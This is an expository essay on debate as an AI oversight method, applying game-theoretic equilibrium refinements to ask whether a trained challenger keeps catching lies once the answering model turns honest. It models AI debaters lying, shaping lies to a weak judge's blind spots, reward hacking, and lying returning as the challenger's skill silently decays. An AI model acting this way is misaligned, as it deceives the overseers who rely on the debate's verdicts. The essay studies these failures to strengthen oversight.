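# Trembling-hand perfection and forced random challenges in debate training

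## Recursive debate and the challenge that honest play never tests

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check directly. One system gives an answer and defends it, a second looks for flaws, and a judge less capable than either decides which argued better. The verdict serves as the reward for training both systems. In recursive debate, the debaters narrow their disagreement step by step to a single small claim, and the judge rules on that claim without ever having to follow the whole argument.

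The method relies on deterrence, since a system has reason to answer honestly if its opponent would competently challenge its lies. But a system that always answers honestly gives its opponent no lies to challenge, so training may never teach the opponent how to challenge them. Game theorists met a similar difficulty when they asked what players should plan to do in situations that their own plans rule out. One of their answers is trembling-hand perfection, which requires players to respond well even to rare mistakes. Forced random challenges are a practical counterpart, in which the trainer imposes disputes that would not arise in honest play.

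### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning. The agents debate during training, but in use an agent can state its answer without a debate.

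Irving and colleagues first illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange leaves out the beaches, the summer weather in Alaska, and Hawaii. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments as a tree and a debate as one path through it. Each agent picks the branch most damaging to the other, so the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. The proposal depends on their hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this is true as an empirical question for each setting.

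Later work often has one agent, Alice, give an answer and defend it while the other, Bob, challenges it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The same model played both parts under different prompts. A weaker model judged each debate eight times, and Alice's reward r was the share of the eight votes that went to her. Bob received 1 − r. The two rewards sum to one instead of zero, but adding a constant to a player's payoffs never changes which of his moves is best, so the analysis of the game stays the same.

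### Zooming in on one claim

Kenton and colleagues showed their judge the entire exchange. Recursive debate is for arguments too large to show in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. Alice submits a large set of changes to a program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function through that input. Bob disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the documented one. A judge can check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the code. Each step that narrows the dispute to a chosen part of the argument is called a zoom-in.

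*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the debate tree that underlies recursive debate. The root is the original claim. Alice splits it into q sub-claims, and a simple rule, agreed in advance, computes the truth of the claim from the truth of its sub-claims. For example, the claim might hold if all its sub-claims hold, or if a majority do. Every sub-claim splits in the same way, and after d levels the tree ends in leaves, which are claims so small that the judge can settle each with one question. The tree has q^d leaves, so ten sub-claims per claim and four levels give 10,000, and the judge sees exactly one of them in a single debate. Alice produces only the parts of the tree that the debate visits.

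Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how recursive debate exposes a lie. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must support her figure by splitting the range in half, so she claims four primes below 8, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. (If her two figures had not added up to seven, she would have lost immediately.) Bob picks the upper half. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks the second range, and she claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and another in the pair 14 and 15. Bob picks 14 and 15, and Alice has to say that 14 is not prime and 15 is. The judge sees that 15 is three times five, and Bob wins after the judge has checked only a few sums and one of the tree's sixteen leaves.

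If a claim is false and its sub-claims would together make it true, then at least one of the sub-claims is false. The same holds at every level below, so a false answer at the root always leaves an unbroken chain of false claims that Bob could follow down to a leaf. When an honest answer is honestly defended, every branch ends in a true leaf, and Bob loses whichever branch he chooses.

Irving and colleagues generalise the result with an idealised judge, a function H that a computer can evaluate quickly. In a debate of two statements, x from Alice and y from Bob, Alice can win on question q exactly when

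∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

that is, when some statement x exists such that the judge rules for her whatever reply y Bob gives. Longer debates add further alternations of "some" and "every". If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory. That class is believed to be far larger than the class of problems the judge could solve alone. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also leans on the words "whatever reply". Alice's statement has to withstand every challenge Bob could make, while any actual debate contains at most one path's worth of them.

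Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described the same idea informally on the podcast AXRP (2021). One debater has a tree in mind, and the other traverses it looking for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, an onlooker can be confident that the whole tree is sound. This inference holds only if the searcher is good at finding flaws, because a Bob who cannot find them also ends at sound leaves. In the record of a single debate, he may look just like a capable Bob facing an honest Alice.

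### The threat in numbers

In game theory a strategy is a complete plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it for debate as a function that takes the question and everything said so far and returns the debater's next message. Bob's strategy therefore includes what he would say in reply to lies that Alice never tells. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater can raise their payoff by changing only their own strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game both agents would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They chose this concept over the simpler one of optimal play because some versions of debate have simultaneous moves, and because debaters of limited capacity can make an open game behave like one with hidden information.

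A simplified debate shows what the concept does and does not settle. Alice either answers honestly or lies. Bob can tell which, and he either lets the answer stand or challenges it by zooming in. When he challenges a lie, he always reaches a sub-claim that the judge can see is false. The payoffs below are invented probabilities of winning, and Bob's is always one minus Alice's.

| Alice's answer | Bob's reply | Alice wins | Bob wins |
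|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Lets it stand | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Honest | Challenges, and the answer survives | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lie | Lets it stand | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lie | Challenges, and hits the flaw | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An unchallenged lie does a little better than the unchallenged truth because Alice can shape a lie to the judge's weaknesses. Without that advantage, she would have no incentive to lie, and there would be nothing to deter. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Alice without Bob. Her reward from the judge kept rising while her answers became less accurate. An answer that survives a challenge gains credibility with the judge, so Bob loses 0.1 when he makes a pointless challenge. The judge also makes mistakes, so even an exposed lie wins one time in five.

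Write c for the probability that Bob challenges when Alice lies. Her chance of winning with a lie is then

0.9(1 − c) + 0.2c = 0.9 − 0.7c.

She gets 0.8 for answering honestly, provided Bob lets honest answers stand. Lying gets her 0.9 − 0.7c on average, where c is the probability that Bob would challenge a lie. She therefore has no reason to lie as long as c is at least 1/7, or about 14 percent.

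If Alice is always honest, Bob does best to let her answers stand, since his payoff is then 0.2 rather than 0.1. The value of c doesn't affect his payoff, because he never has occasion to use it. So Alice's honesty, together with any c from 1/7 to 1, is a Nash equilibrium.

This game has no equilibrium in which Alice sometimes lies. If she lied with any positive probability, Bob would gain by challenging every lie, which wins him 0.8 instead of 0.1. Lying would then give Alice 0.2, while honesty gives her at least 0.8, so she would stop lying. Alice is therefore honest in every equilibrium, as Irving and colleagues hoped, but infinitely many strategies for Bob support that outcome.

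| Probability c that Bob challenges a lie | Alice's payoff if she lies | Bob's payoff if Alice is honest | Bob's payoff if Alice lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1/7 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the third column, Bob earns 0.2 in both the second and last rows, so neither a thousand honest debates nor his record of wins would reveal which of the two strategies he is using. Yet the second-row strategy leaves Alice exactly indifferent between truth and lies, while the last-row strategy lowers her payoff by 0.6 if she lies. Even the Bob in the top row, who would never challenge anything, earns the same 0.2 until Alice tries a lie.

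### Off-path play and credibility

A position is off-path if the debaters never reach it when both follow their current strategies. In the honest equilibria, every position after a lie is off-path. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) distinguishes the equilibrium path, which is the moves players actually make, from the equilibrium, which also includes their responses to deviations. These responses include threats, and Rasmusen writes that a threat "has an influence even if it is never used". Bob's challenge is a threat of this kind.

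Nash equilibrium does little to rule out such threats. It requires only that each player's strategy do well against the other's actual strategy, so a player can have a foolish plan for a position that never arises. The usual remedy is subgame perfection. A subgame begins at a position where the player to move knows exactly what has happened, and it contains everything that could follow. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies also form a Nash equilibrium within every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced this idea in 1965 and called it perfection. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, judged that name premature, renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a stricter concept that uses small probabilities of error, or trembles.

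In the example, the requirement leaves a single equilibrium. The position after a lie begins a subgame because Bob knows that Alice has lied. (If he could not recognise a lie, the positions after a lie and after an honest answer would look the same to him, and neither would begin a subgame.) His payoff after a lie is 0.1 + 0.7c, which is highest at c = 1. He lets an honest answer stand. Alice anticipates this and answers honestly, since honesty gives her 0.8 and a lie would give her 0.2. Bob's best plan is to challenge every lie, although a challenge probability of 1/7 would be enough to deter her, and he never carries out the plan because she never lies.

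Economists developed these tools mainly to expose empty threats. In Rasmusen's example, a monopolist threatens a price war against any firm that enters its market. If the rival believes the threat and stays out, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But once a rival has entered, fighting earns the monopolist 0 and sharing the market earns it 50, so a sensible rival ignores the threat and enters. The threat is not credible, and the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. In debate, Bob's threat is credible as far as incentives go, because carrying it out raises his chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.8. Nobody needs to bind him to it in advance.

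This is encouraging for the design of the game, but it assumes that Bob reasons correctly about each position when he reaches it. A trained model may not, because it acts on the dispositions it acquired in training.

### From a rational Bob to a trained one

Reinforcement learning changes a model according to the rewards of the moves it makes. If Alice is honest in every debate, Bob never has a lie to challenge, so his training data never includes the 0.8 he would earn for a successful challenge. It does include the 0.1 he loses each time he challenges an honest answer. Training therefore pushes him towards not challenging answers, and only his ability to tell a lie from the truth prevents him from learning to leave lies unchallenged too.

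Irving and colleagues described the danger in their original proposal. Both agents learn to be honest and, along the way, to point out flaws. Once both are honest, they forget how to point out flaws, or at least lies, so one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play, training a model against copies of itself, should settle stably on optimal play. OpenAI also acknowledged in *AI safety via debate* (2018), its web announcement of the proposal, that self-play had worked well for Go and other games but without theoretical guarantees.

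For a challenge to be credible, Bob must be able to find the flaw as well as be willing to challenge. The example made the strong assumption that his challenges always hit the flaw. Li and colleagues point out that the original PSPACE result requires Bob to determine for himself which of Alice's sub-claims are flawed, and that this may take far more computation than producing the sub-claims did. If he challenges the wrong sub-claim, Alice still receives 0.9, as she does for any answer that survives. If his challenges hit the flaw only half the time, he must challenge at least 2/7 of lies to deter them, twice the earlier figure. If they hit it less than one time in seven, Alice gains by lying even when he challenges every lie.

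The experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives encouraging evidence about trained debaters, but it does not test this difficulty. With Bob in the game, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining as it had without him. But Bob spoke in every debate, so his criticism was never an unused threat. He also always had mistakes to work on, since about a quarter of Alice's answers to new problems were wrong even at her best. The hard case for deterrence comes later, when Alice is right or honest so often that Bob almost never encounters a lie. Game theory can show that he should challenge the next one, but the game's payoffs do not establish what in his training would make him willing to do so and able to find the flaw.

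## What trembling-hand perfection requires

Subgame perfection settles the running example only because Bob can recognise a lie. It can fail when a player has to respond without knowing exactly what has happened. Selten acknowledged in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that there were still difficulties with the parts of a game that play doesn't reach.

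*Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, by Miltersen and Sørensen, illustrates the gap with a card game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a pack of 52 cards. The first player may end the game at no cost, or may offer the second player $1,000 for saying correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. The second player should say that it isn't, which is right 51 times in 52. Yet standard game-theory software returned an equilibrium in which the first player ends the game and the second player would have guessed the ace. Because the first player never makes the offer, the second player loses nothing by planning a bad guess. Subgame perfection cannot exclude this equilibrium, because the second player does not know the top card.

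### Every move gets a minimum probability

Selten's remedy is to suppose that the first player sometimes asks the question by mistake. *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games* (Farina and Gatti, 2016) gives the formal definition. A perturbed game is the original game with the added rule that a player must choose each available move a with probability at least l(a) > 0. The minimums at any decision point add up to less than one, so the player still has a choice. In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player plays every inferior move with only its minimum probability.

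The next step is to shrink all the minimums towards zero. A pair of strategies π is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if, for some sequence of minimums l₁, l₂, … that tends to zero,

π = lim π(l_k), where π(l_k) is an equilibrium of the game perturbed by l_k.

One suitable sequence is enough. McDonald and Wagner write the probability of a move in a way that shows what this leaves open:

p̂ = (1 − ε)p + εq.

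Here p is the probability that the player intends the move, ε is the probability of a slip, and q is the probability that a slip produces this move. Trembling-hand perfection considers the limit as ε goes to zero. In that limit, q must be positive for every move but is otherwise unrestricted.

In the running example, suppose that every move has the same minimum probability ε, which must be below 1/2. Alice now lies with some probability a that is at least ε. Bob's challenge rate c affects his payoff only through the term

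a(0.1 + 0.7c).

Since a is positive, this term rises with c, so Bob sets c as high as the rule allows, at 1 − ε. Challenging an honest answer still lowers his payoff by 0.1, so he does that with probability only ε. Alice's payoff is then 0.8 + 0.1ε from honesty and 0.2 + 0.7ε from a lie. Honesty gives her the higher payoff, so she lies with only the minimum probability, ε. The perturbed game has no other equilibrium. As ε goes to 0, the probability that Alice lies goes to 0 and c goes to 1.

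Of the challenge rates from 1/7 to 1 that supported honesty as a Nash equilibrium, only c = 1 satisfies trembling-hand perfection, as was true of subgame perfection. Any lower rate reduces Bob's expected payoff whenever lies have positive probability. This holds for any positive minimum probabilities, equal or not, so the result in this example doesn't depend on how Alice's mistakes are distributed.

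### Slips in whole plans and slips in single moves

Selten's definition applies the minimum probability to each move separately. It treats a player as a team of agents, one for each decision point, who share the same payoff but tremble independently. The result is an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Another version treats the choice of a complete plan for the game as a single move and gives every plan a minimum probability. The limit is then a normal-form perfect equilibrium. Miltersen and Sørensen cite the result that, with two players, a Nash equilibrium is normal-form perfect exactly when neither player uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. In the running example, challenging every lie dominates letting some stand, so both versions select c = 1.

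Normal-form perfection, in which players tremble over whole plans, and extensive-form perfection, in which they tremble separately at each move, can give different results in longer games. Miltersen and Sørensen add a last move to Guess-the-Ace, in which the first player may hand over a further $1,000 after hearing the guess. Under normal-form perfection, the second player may again guess the ace, because he can suppose that the first player's most likely slip is a faulty plan to ask for a guess and then give the extra money only if the guess is the ace. Under extensive-form perfection, a second slip is rare whichever guess he makes, so the chance of extra money gives him no reason to choose the ace. Etessami (2014) notes in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* that a normal-form perfect equilibrium need not even be subgame perfect.

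In debate, the corresponding excuse for Bob to let a lie stand would be that he expects Alice, having lied, to make a larger blunder later if he keeps quiet. Extensive-form perfection rules this out by assuming that her slips are unrelated. That assumption suits a theory of credible challenges, but it is a strong one to make about trained models, whose errors may well share a cause.

### When Bob cannot see where the flaw is

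The running example also assumes that a challenge always targets the flaw. Suppose instead that a false answer rests on two sub-claims, left and right, and that Alice puts the error in one of them. Bob can tell that the answer is false but not which sub-claim is false. He can let the answer stand, challenge the left or challenge the right. As before, Alice gets 0.2 if he challenges the false sub-claim and 0.9 otherwise.

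Bob challenges the left with probability c_L and the right with probability c_R. Alice earns 0.9 − 0.7c_L from an error on the left and 0.9 − 0.7c_R from one on the right. She stays honest as long as both probabilities are at least 1/7. There is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which Bob's strategy is to challenge each side one time in seven and let the other five lies in seven stand. This equilibrium is also subgame perfect, because Bob moves without knowing which of the two lies he faces.

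David Kreps and Robert Wilson addressed such cases in 1982 with sequential equilibrium. It specifies a player's strategy and his beliefs, which are the probabilities he assigns at each decision point to the positions he might be in. His strategy must be the best one given those beliefs, and the beliefs must be the limit of those he would form by Bayes' rule if every move had at least a small probability. If Bob thinks the error is on the left with probability μ, challenging the left earns him 0.1 + 0.7μ, challenging the right earns 0.1 + 0.7(1 − μ), and letting the lie stand earns 0.1. At least one of the challenges is always better than letting the lie stand, so c_L + c_R = 1. Bob must also be willing to challenge either side, because otherwise Alice would put her errors on the side he never challenges, and he is willing only if μ = 1/2. Any c_L from 1/7 to 6/7 then meets the requirements.

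Sequential equilibrium uses possible mistakes only to form beliefs about past play, while trembling-hand perfection also requires players to allow for future mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen show the difference in a three-card poker game. Sequential equilibrium allows a player who holds the ace, and so cannot lose, to just call a bet, since a sensible opponent would never call a raise. A player who allows for future mistakes raises instead, because the opponent might call by accident.

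In the game with the hidden flaw, perfection permits the same range of divisions as sequential equilibrium, but the trembles can determine which one results. Suppose that Alice must put an error on the left with probability at least 2ε and on the right with probability at least ε. Bob would like to challenge only the left, where errors are more likely, but Alice would then lie on the right on purpose. In the perturbed game's equilibrium, Bob challenges the right just often enough to make Alice indifferent between lying there and being honest. She errs there with probability 2ε, which makes both sides equally likely to hold the flaw and leaves Bob indifferent between them. In the limit, he challenges the left 6/7 of the time and the right 1/7. Alice's payoff is then 0.3 from an error on the left and 0.8 from either an error on the right or honesty. Swapping the two minimums swaps the two challenge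 rates.

Alice never lies in the limit, but which lies would lower her payoff depends on their relative frequencies as she approaches that limit. This is a serious objection to using perfection as a guide, and it matters in practice when a trainer plants some lies more often than others.

Roger Myerson proposed a restriction on trembles in 1978. He had noticed that the set of perfect equilibria can change when one adds a move so bad that no player would ever choose it, simply because the new move is one more possible mistake. In his proper equilibrium, costlier mistakes are much rarer. If strategy s earns a player less than strategy s′, their probabilities must satisfy

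p(s) ≤ ε p(s′),

and the equilibrium is again a limit as ε goes to zero.

With the hidden flaw, this restriction requires Bob to challenge each side half the time, so a lie earns Alice 0.55 wherever she puts the error. If Bob challenged the left more than the right, an error on the left would lower Alice's payoff more than one on the right, and so would be far rarer. Bob would then do better to challenge the right, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out a bias to the right.

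*Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) studies a similar problem in a game called Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning. One player hides a penny heads or tails up, and the other wins it by guessing correctly. Before the guess, the hider can also give the guesser a penny, which is a mistake. Weaker refinements allow a guesser who has received this gift to always guess heads. A proper strategy must guess heads and tails with equal probability, because a hider who has made one mistake may still be clever enough to exploit a predictable guesser.

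They also interpret proper equilibrium in a way that suits training. In another of their games, the first player chooses between two positions. The opponent's mistake would gain her 1 in the first position and 2 in the second. If she always chose the second, the opponent could put all his practice into avoiding that mistake. Under the proper strategy, she chooses the first position two-thirds of the time and the second a third of the time, which makes the two equally worth practising for. Real mistakes may not follow this pattern. Reinforcement learning does penalise serious mistakes more heavily, but only those that occur in training, and a blind spot can produce a serious mistake as easily as a minor one.

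### Whose future mistakes count

Extensive-form perfection requires players to allow for their own future mistakes as well as their opponent's. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) illustrate this with a one-player game in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*. In a debate version of that game, Alice can rest her case on a statement the judge can check now, or open another round in which she wins if she picks the right reply and loses if she picks the wrong one. With perfect play she wins either way. If she might make a mistake in the extra round, resting her case now is better, however small the risk, so extensive-form perfection requires it.

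Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, from 1984, drops this requirement. Each player allows for others' past and future mistakes but assumes he will make none himself from now on. Alice may then take either route.

Jean-François Mertens argued that van Damme's concept was the better one. *Two examples on strategic equilibrium* (Mertens, 1992) presents a game in which each player has a single dominant strategy, yet playing those strategies is not extensive-form perfect. Two players vote in secret on which of them will do an easy job, and both gain if it is done correctly. If each votes for himself, chance picks one of them. If each votes for the other, an outsider does the job and never fails. Voting for oneself and then doing the job properly is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. But with trembles, one player must be at least as likely as the other to bungle the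 job, and that player votes for his colleague because he might make a mistake himself. Mertens found it ironic that the "quasi" concept was "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself".

Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, quote this verdict with some sympathy but also object to it. They find it odd that a player in a world where mistakes happen should risk a future slip when she could secure the same payoff at once. In their compromise, players allow for their own slips but treat them as infinitely less likely than everyone else's. This cannot fully satisfy supporters of both extensive-form perfection and quasi-perfection, because Blume and Meier also give a game in which no equilibrium has both properties.

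The dispute depends on ties between payoffs. *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (Pimienta and Shen) proves that quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium coincide in generic games, which exclude only exceptional combinations of payoffs, such as certain ties. Together with an earlier result, this means that extensive-form perfect equilibrium also coincides with them in those games. In the running example, Bob gains 0.7 by challenging a lie, and a vanishing chance of his own error cannot outweigh that. The result is less reassuring for actual debates, because if every debate ends in a plain win or loss, the only payoffs are 0 and 1, and such ties are common.

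| Concept | What it assumes about mistakes | Bob's challenge rates when the flaw is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nothing | Each at least 1/7; he may let some lies stand |
| Subgame perfect | Nothing, but play must be sensible in every subgame | The same as Nash |
| Sequential | Past mistakes shape beliefs | Each at least 1/7, adding up to 1 |
| Extensive-form perfect | Anyone may slip at any later move | Each at least 1/7, adding up to 1 |
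| Quasi-perfect | Only others will slip from now on | Each at least 1/7, adding up to 1 |
| Proper | Costlier mistakes are much rarer | 1/2 each |

### What refinement adds in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's Nash strategy guarantees the value of the game, the most that player can be sure of against any opponent. In the running example, Bob's share of the value is 0.2, which he secures by challenging one lie in seven. Perfection cannot raise that guarantee, but it ensures that Bob takes full advantage when Alice departs from her best strategy.

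Miltersen and Sørensen describe a player with an unrefined Nash strategy as one who returns gifts. In an example they take from Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, a player is sure of winning $1, and her opponent then blunders and gives her the chance to win $10,000. If she follows a Nash strategy, she may still take the $1.

For a poker program, this is a missed profit. In debate, Bob's punishment is meant to keep Alice honest, and its size is the margin of safety. A merely adequate challenger, who challenges one lie in seven, gives the same guarantee on paper as a perfect one, who challenges every lie. But suppose the judge becomes easier to fool, so that exposed lies win more often than the 20 percent assumed so far. Lying becomes Alice's better strategy against the adequate challenger as soon as that figure passes 20 percent, while against the perfect one it has to pass 80 percent.

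Refinement can also improve the guarantee when a player assembles a strategy from separately solved pieces. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) examined programs that start with a rough strategy for a whole game and improve one part of it during play. To do this safely, the program solves an auxiliary game in which the opponent can either enter that part or take the payoff he could already have had. If he prefers not to enter, almost any plan for the part counts as an equilibrium. In the paper's variant of Matching Pennies, one such plan forfeits half the time, although forfeiting is always the worst move. The opponent may well reach that part in the full game, where the program would then use the plan. Kubíček and colleagues therefore required the opponent to enter with a small positive probability. In standard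 benchmark games, this could cut exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent gains beyond the game's value, by more than half. It helped even against rational opponents, because they reached positions in the real game that equilibrium play in the auxiliary game had avoided.

### How hard refined equilibria are to compute

Debate's zero-sum structure also makes these equilibria easier to compute. Farina and Gatti proved that linear programming finds an extensive-form perfect equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game tree. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) lists polynomial-time results for eight other refinements, including sequential, quasi-perfect and normal-form proper equilibrium, and adds a ninth for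 a version of proper equilibrium that ranks mistakes move by move.

Farina and Gatti also showed that the problem becomes PPAD-complete if the players' payoffs do not add up to a constant. A path-following procedure is certain to solve any problem in the class PPAD, but it may take an exponential number of steps, and researchers doubt that the hardest problems in the class have fast algorithms. A trainer could accidentally make debate a non-constant-sum game, for instance by giving Alice a bonus for brevity without deducting the same amount from Bob's score.

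With three or more players, exact equilibria may involve irrational numbers, so the task is to get within a chosen distance of a perfect equilibrium. Etessami proved this task complete for FIXP_a, the class of problems that amount to approximating a fixed point of a function built from simple arithmetic. Approximating a Nash equilibrium belongs to the same class, so finding a perfect equilibrium is no harder in this sense. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a normal-form proper equilibrium in a game tree is also no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. But in polytope games, a more general class that describes each player's options by linear constraints, finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players.

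In *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium*, Etessami, Hansen and colleagues (2014) point out that verifying a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard in games with three or more players, while verifying a Nash equilibrium is easy.

None of these algorithms could run on a real debate, because the computation they need depends on the size of the full game tree. If each debater chose among only 1,000 possible messages, a debate of six messages would have 10^18 endings. The zero-sum results show that perfection poses no special obstacle in principle, but a trainer has to approximate it through learning.

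### A limit is not a training setting

Perfection describes what happens as ε goes to zero, but a training run has to use a positive ε. In the running example the difference is small. At ε = 0.01, Bob challenges 99 percent of lies and Alice lies in 1 percent of debates.

Longer debates are less forgiving. Suppose that after challenging a lie Bob must choose between two sub-claims at each of 20 levels, that he can see which one is false, and that a single wrong choice lets the lie survive. Each wrong choice has probability ε, as does failing to challenge in the first place. Alice's payoff from a lie is then

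0.9 − 0.7(1 − ε)^21.

At ε = 0.01 this is about 0.33, and honesty earns her 0.801. At ε = 0.1 it is about 0.82, and honesty earns her 0.81. The trembles are meant to make Bob's challenge credible, but at ε = 0.1 they make it ineffective. She therefore lies as often as the rules allow, although she is always honest in the limit as ε goes to 0.

Theorists avoid the problem by treating ε as a symbol, or by making it so small that shrinking it further changes nothing. Ganzfried warns that solving a game at one small value of ε does not establish what happens in the limit, and derives a value that is always small enough. That value is about one in seven billion even for a system of ten equations with the smallest possible coefficients. Many games, including the running example, tolerate far larger trembles, but a trainer cannot tell from the definition whether a particular game does. For games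 with three or more players, Etessami and colleagues' bound shrinks doubly exponentially with the size of the game.

Values of ε this small are useless for training. Bob's incentive to challenge, averaged over all debates, is 0.7ε. Any positive incentive is enough to determine an equilibrium, because a perfectly rational Bob acts on the smallest advantage, but a Bob who learns from experience needs to encounter some lies. In a million debates, he encounters about 10,000 lies if ε is 0.01 and about one if ε is one in a million.

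## Self-play, unused challenges and a minimum probability for every move

Without trembles, Bob can practise only on the lies Alice happens to tell, so how fast he learns depends on how often she lies.

### Why Bob stops learning

Policy-gradient methods, a common way of training language models with rewards, change a model's parameters in the direction that most increases its expected reward J. A standard formula splits that direction into contributions from each position s:

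∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_m Q(s, m) ∇π(m | s).

Here d(s) is the probability that a debate reaches position s, π(m | s) is the probability that the model makes move m there, and Q(s, m) is the expected reward after that move. Each position's contribution is multiplied by d(s), so a position that arises in one debate in a thousand contributes a thousandth of what it would if it arose in every debate, and an off-path position, which debates never reach, contributes nothing.

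In the running example, suppose that Alice lies with probability a and that Bob challenges lies with probability c and honest answers with probability b. His average payoff is

(1 − a)(0.2 − 0.1b) + a(0.1 + 0.7c).

Raising c increases this payoff at a rate of 0.7a. The rate is 0.35 if Alice lies half the time and 0.0007 if she lies once in a thousand debates. When Alice lies less often, Bob still learns as much from each lie, since challenging it still gains him 0.7, but he meets fewer lies.

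Bob's own improvement is what removes the lies. To see where this leads, suppose that both players learn continuously and at the same speed, and that Bob already lets honest answers stand. Each player's log-odds for a move rise at a rate equal to the move's advantage times the probability of reaching the decision. (Game theorists call this replicator dynamics.) Then

da/dt = a(1 − a)(0.1 − 0.7c) and dc/dt = 0.7a c(1 − c).

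Along any path that obeys these two equations, the quantity

0.1 ln c + 0.6 ln(1 − c) + 0.7 ln(1 − a)

stays constant, so the starting point determines where Bob ends up. If Alice begins by lying in 10 percent of debates and Bob by challenging half of her lies, the lies die out when his challenge rate has reached only 57 percent. If she begins by lying half the time, he reaches 79 percent. Trembling-hand perfection requires 100 percent. Bob stops short because Alice needs only a challenge rate above 1/7 to start giving up lies, and his lessons end when she does.

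### Drift and forgetting

A challenge rate of 57 percent would be more than enough to deter Alice if it lasted, but once she is honest, the payoffs don't keep it there. Random noise in the updates or training on other tasks can change c.

The 0.1 that Bob loses by challenging an honest answer is a more systematic cause. A neural network uses the same parameters at every position, so part of that lesson may carry over to lies. If a tenth of it does, Bob's log-odds of challenging a lie change at the rate

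0.7a − 0.01(1 − a),

which is negative whenever a is below about 1.4 percent. An honest Alice therefore gradually trains Bob to leave lies alone, and his rewards give the trainer no warning.

Below 1/7, Alice does better by lying. She may take a long time to discover this, because her probability of lying shrank almost to zero during the honest period and has to grow back. The delay gives Bob more time to forget. The table uses the two equations above to show what happens when lies return, assuming that Bob forgets nothing more during that period.

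| Bob's challenge rate when lies return | Peak share of debates with a lie | Bob's challenge rate after lies die out again |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 19% |
| 5% | 6% | 29% |
| 1% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 66% |

Although the model is crude, its pattern matches the relapse into lying that Irving and colleagues feared but had not observed in an experiment.

The outbreaks correct themselves here because Bob's skill is a single number that recovers as soon as he encounters lies. Finding a flaw in a long argument is a more complex skill and could take much longer to relearn. Bob's decline is harmless if Alice never learns again, since she can answer without a debate once deployed. It is dangerous if the trainer keeps training her or stops the run during an outbreak.

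### Beliefs that experience never corrects

Between Bob's decline and her next lie, Alice is honest because her experience is outdated. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) named such situations. A self-confirming equilibrium requires every player to do as well as he can given what he expects the others to do, but his expectations have to be correct only along the path of play. Players who repeat such an equilibrium never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs.

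Self-confirming equilibrium is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium. In the running example, honesty is a Nash equilibrium only if Bob would challenge at least one lie in seven. It is self-confirming as long as Alice believes he would, even if he would challenge none. A trained model may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but its learned estimate of what a lie would earn plays the same role and can be just as out of date.

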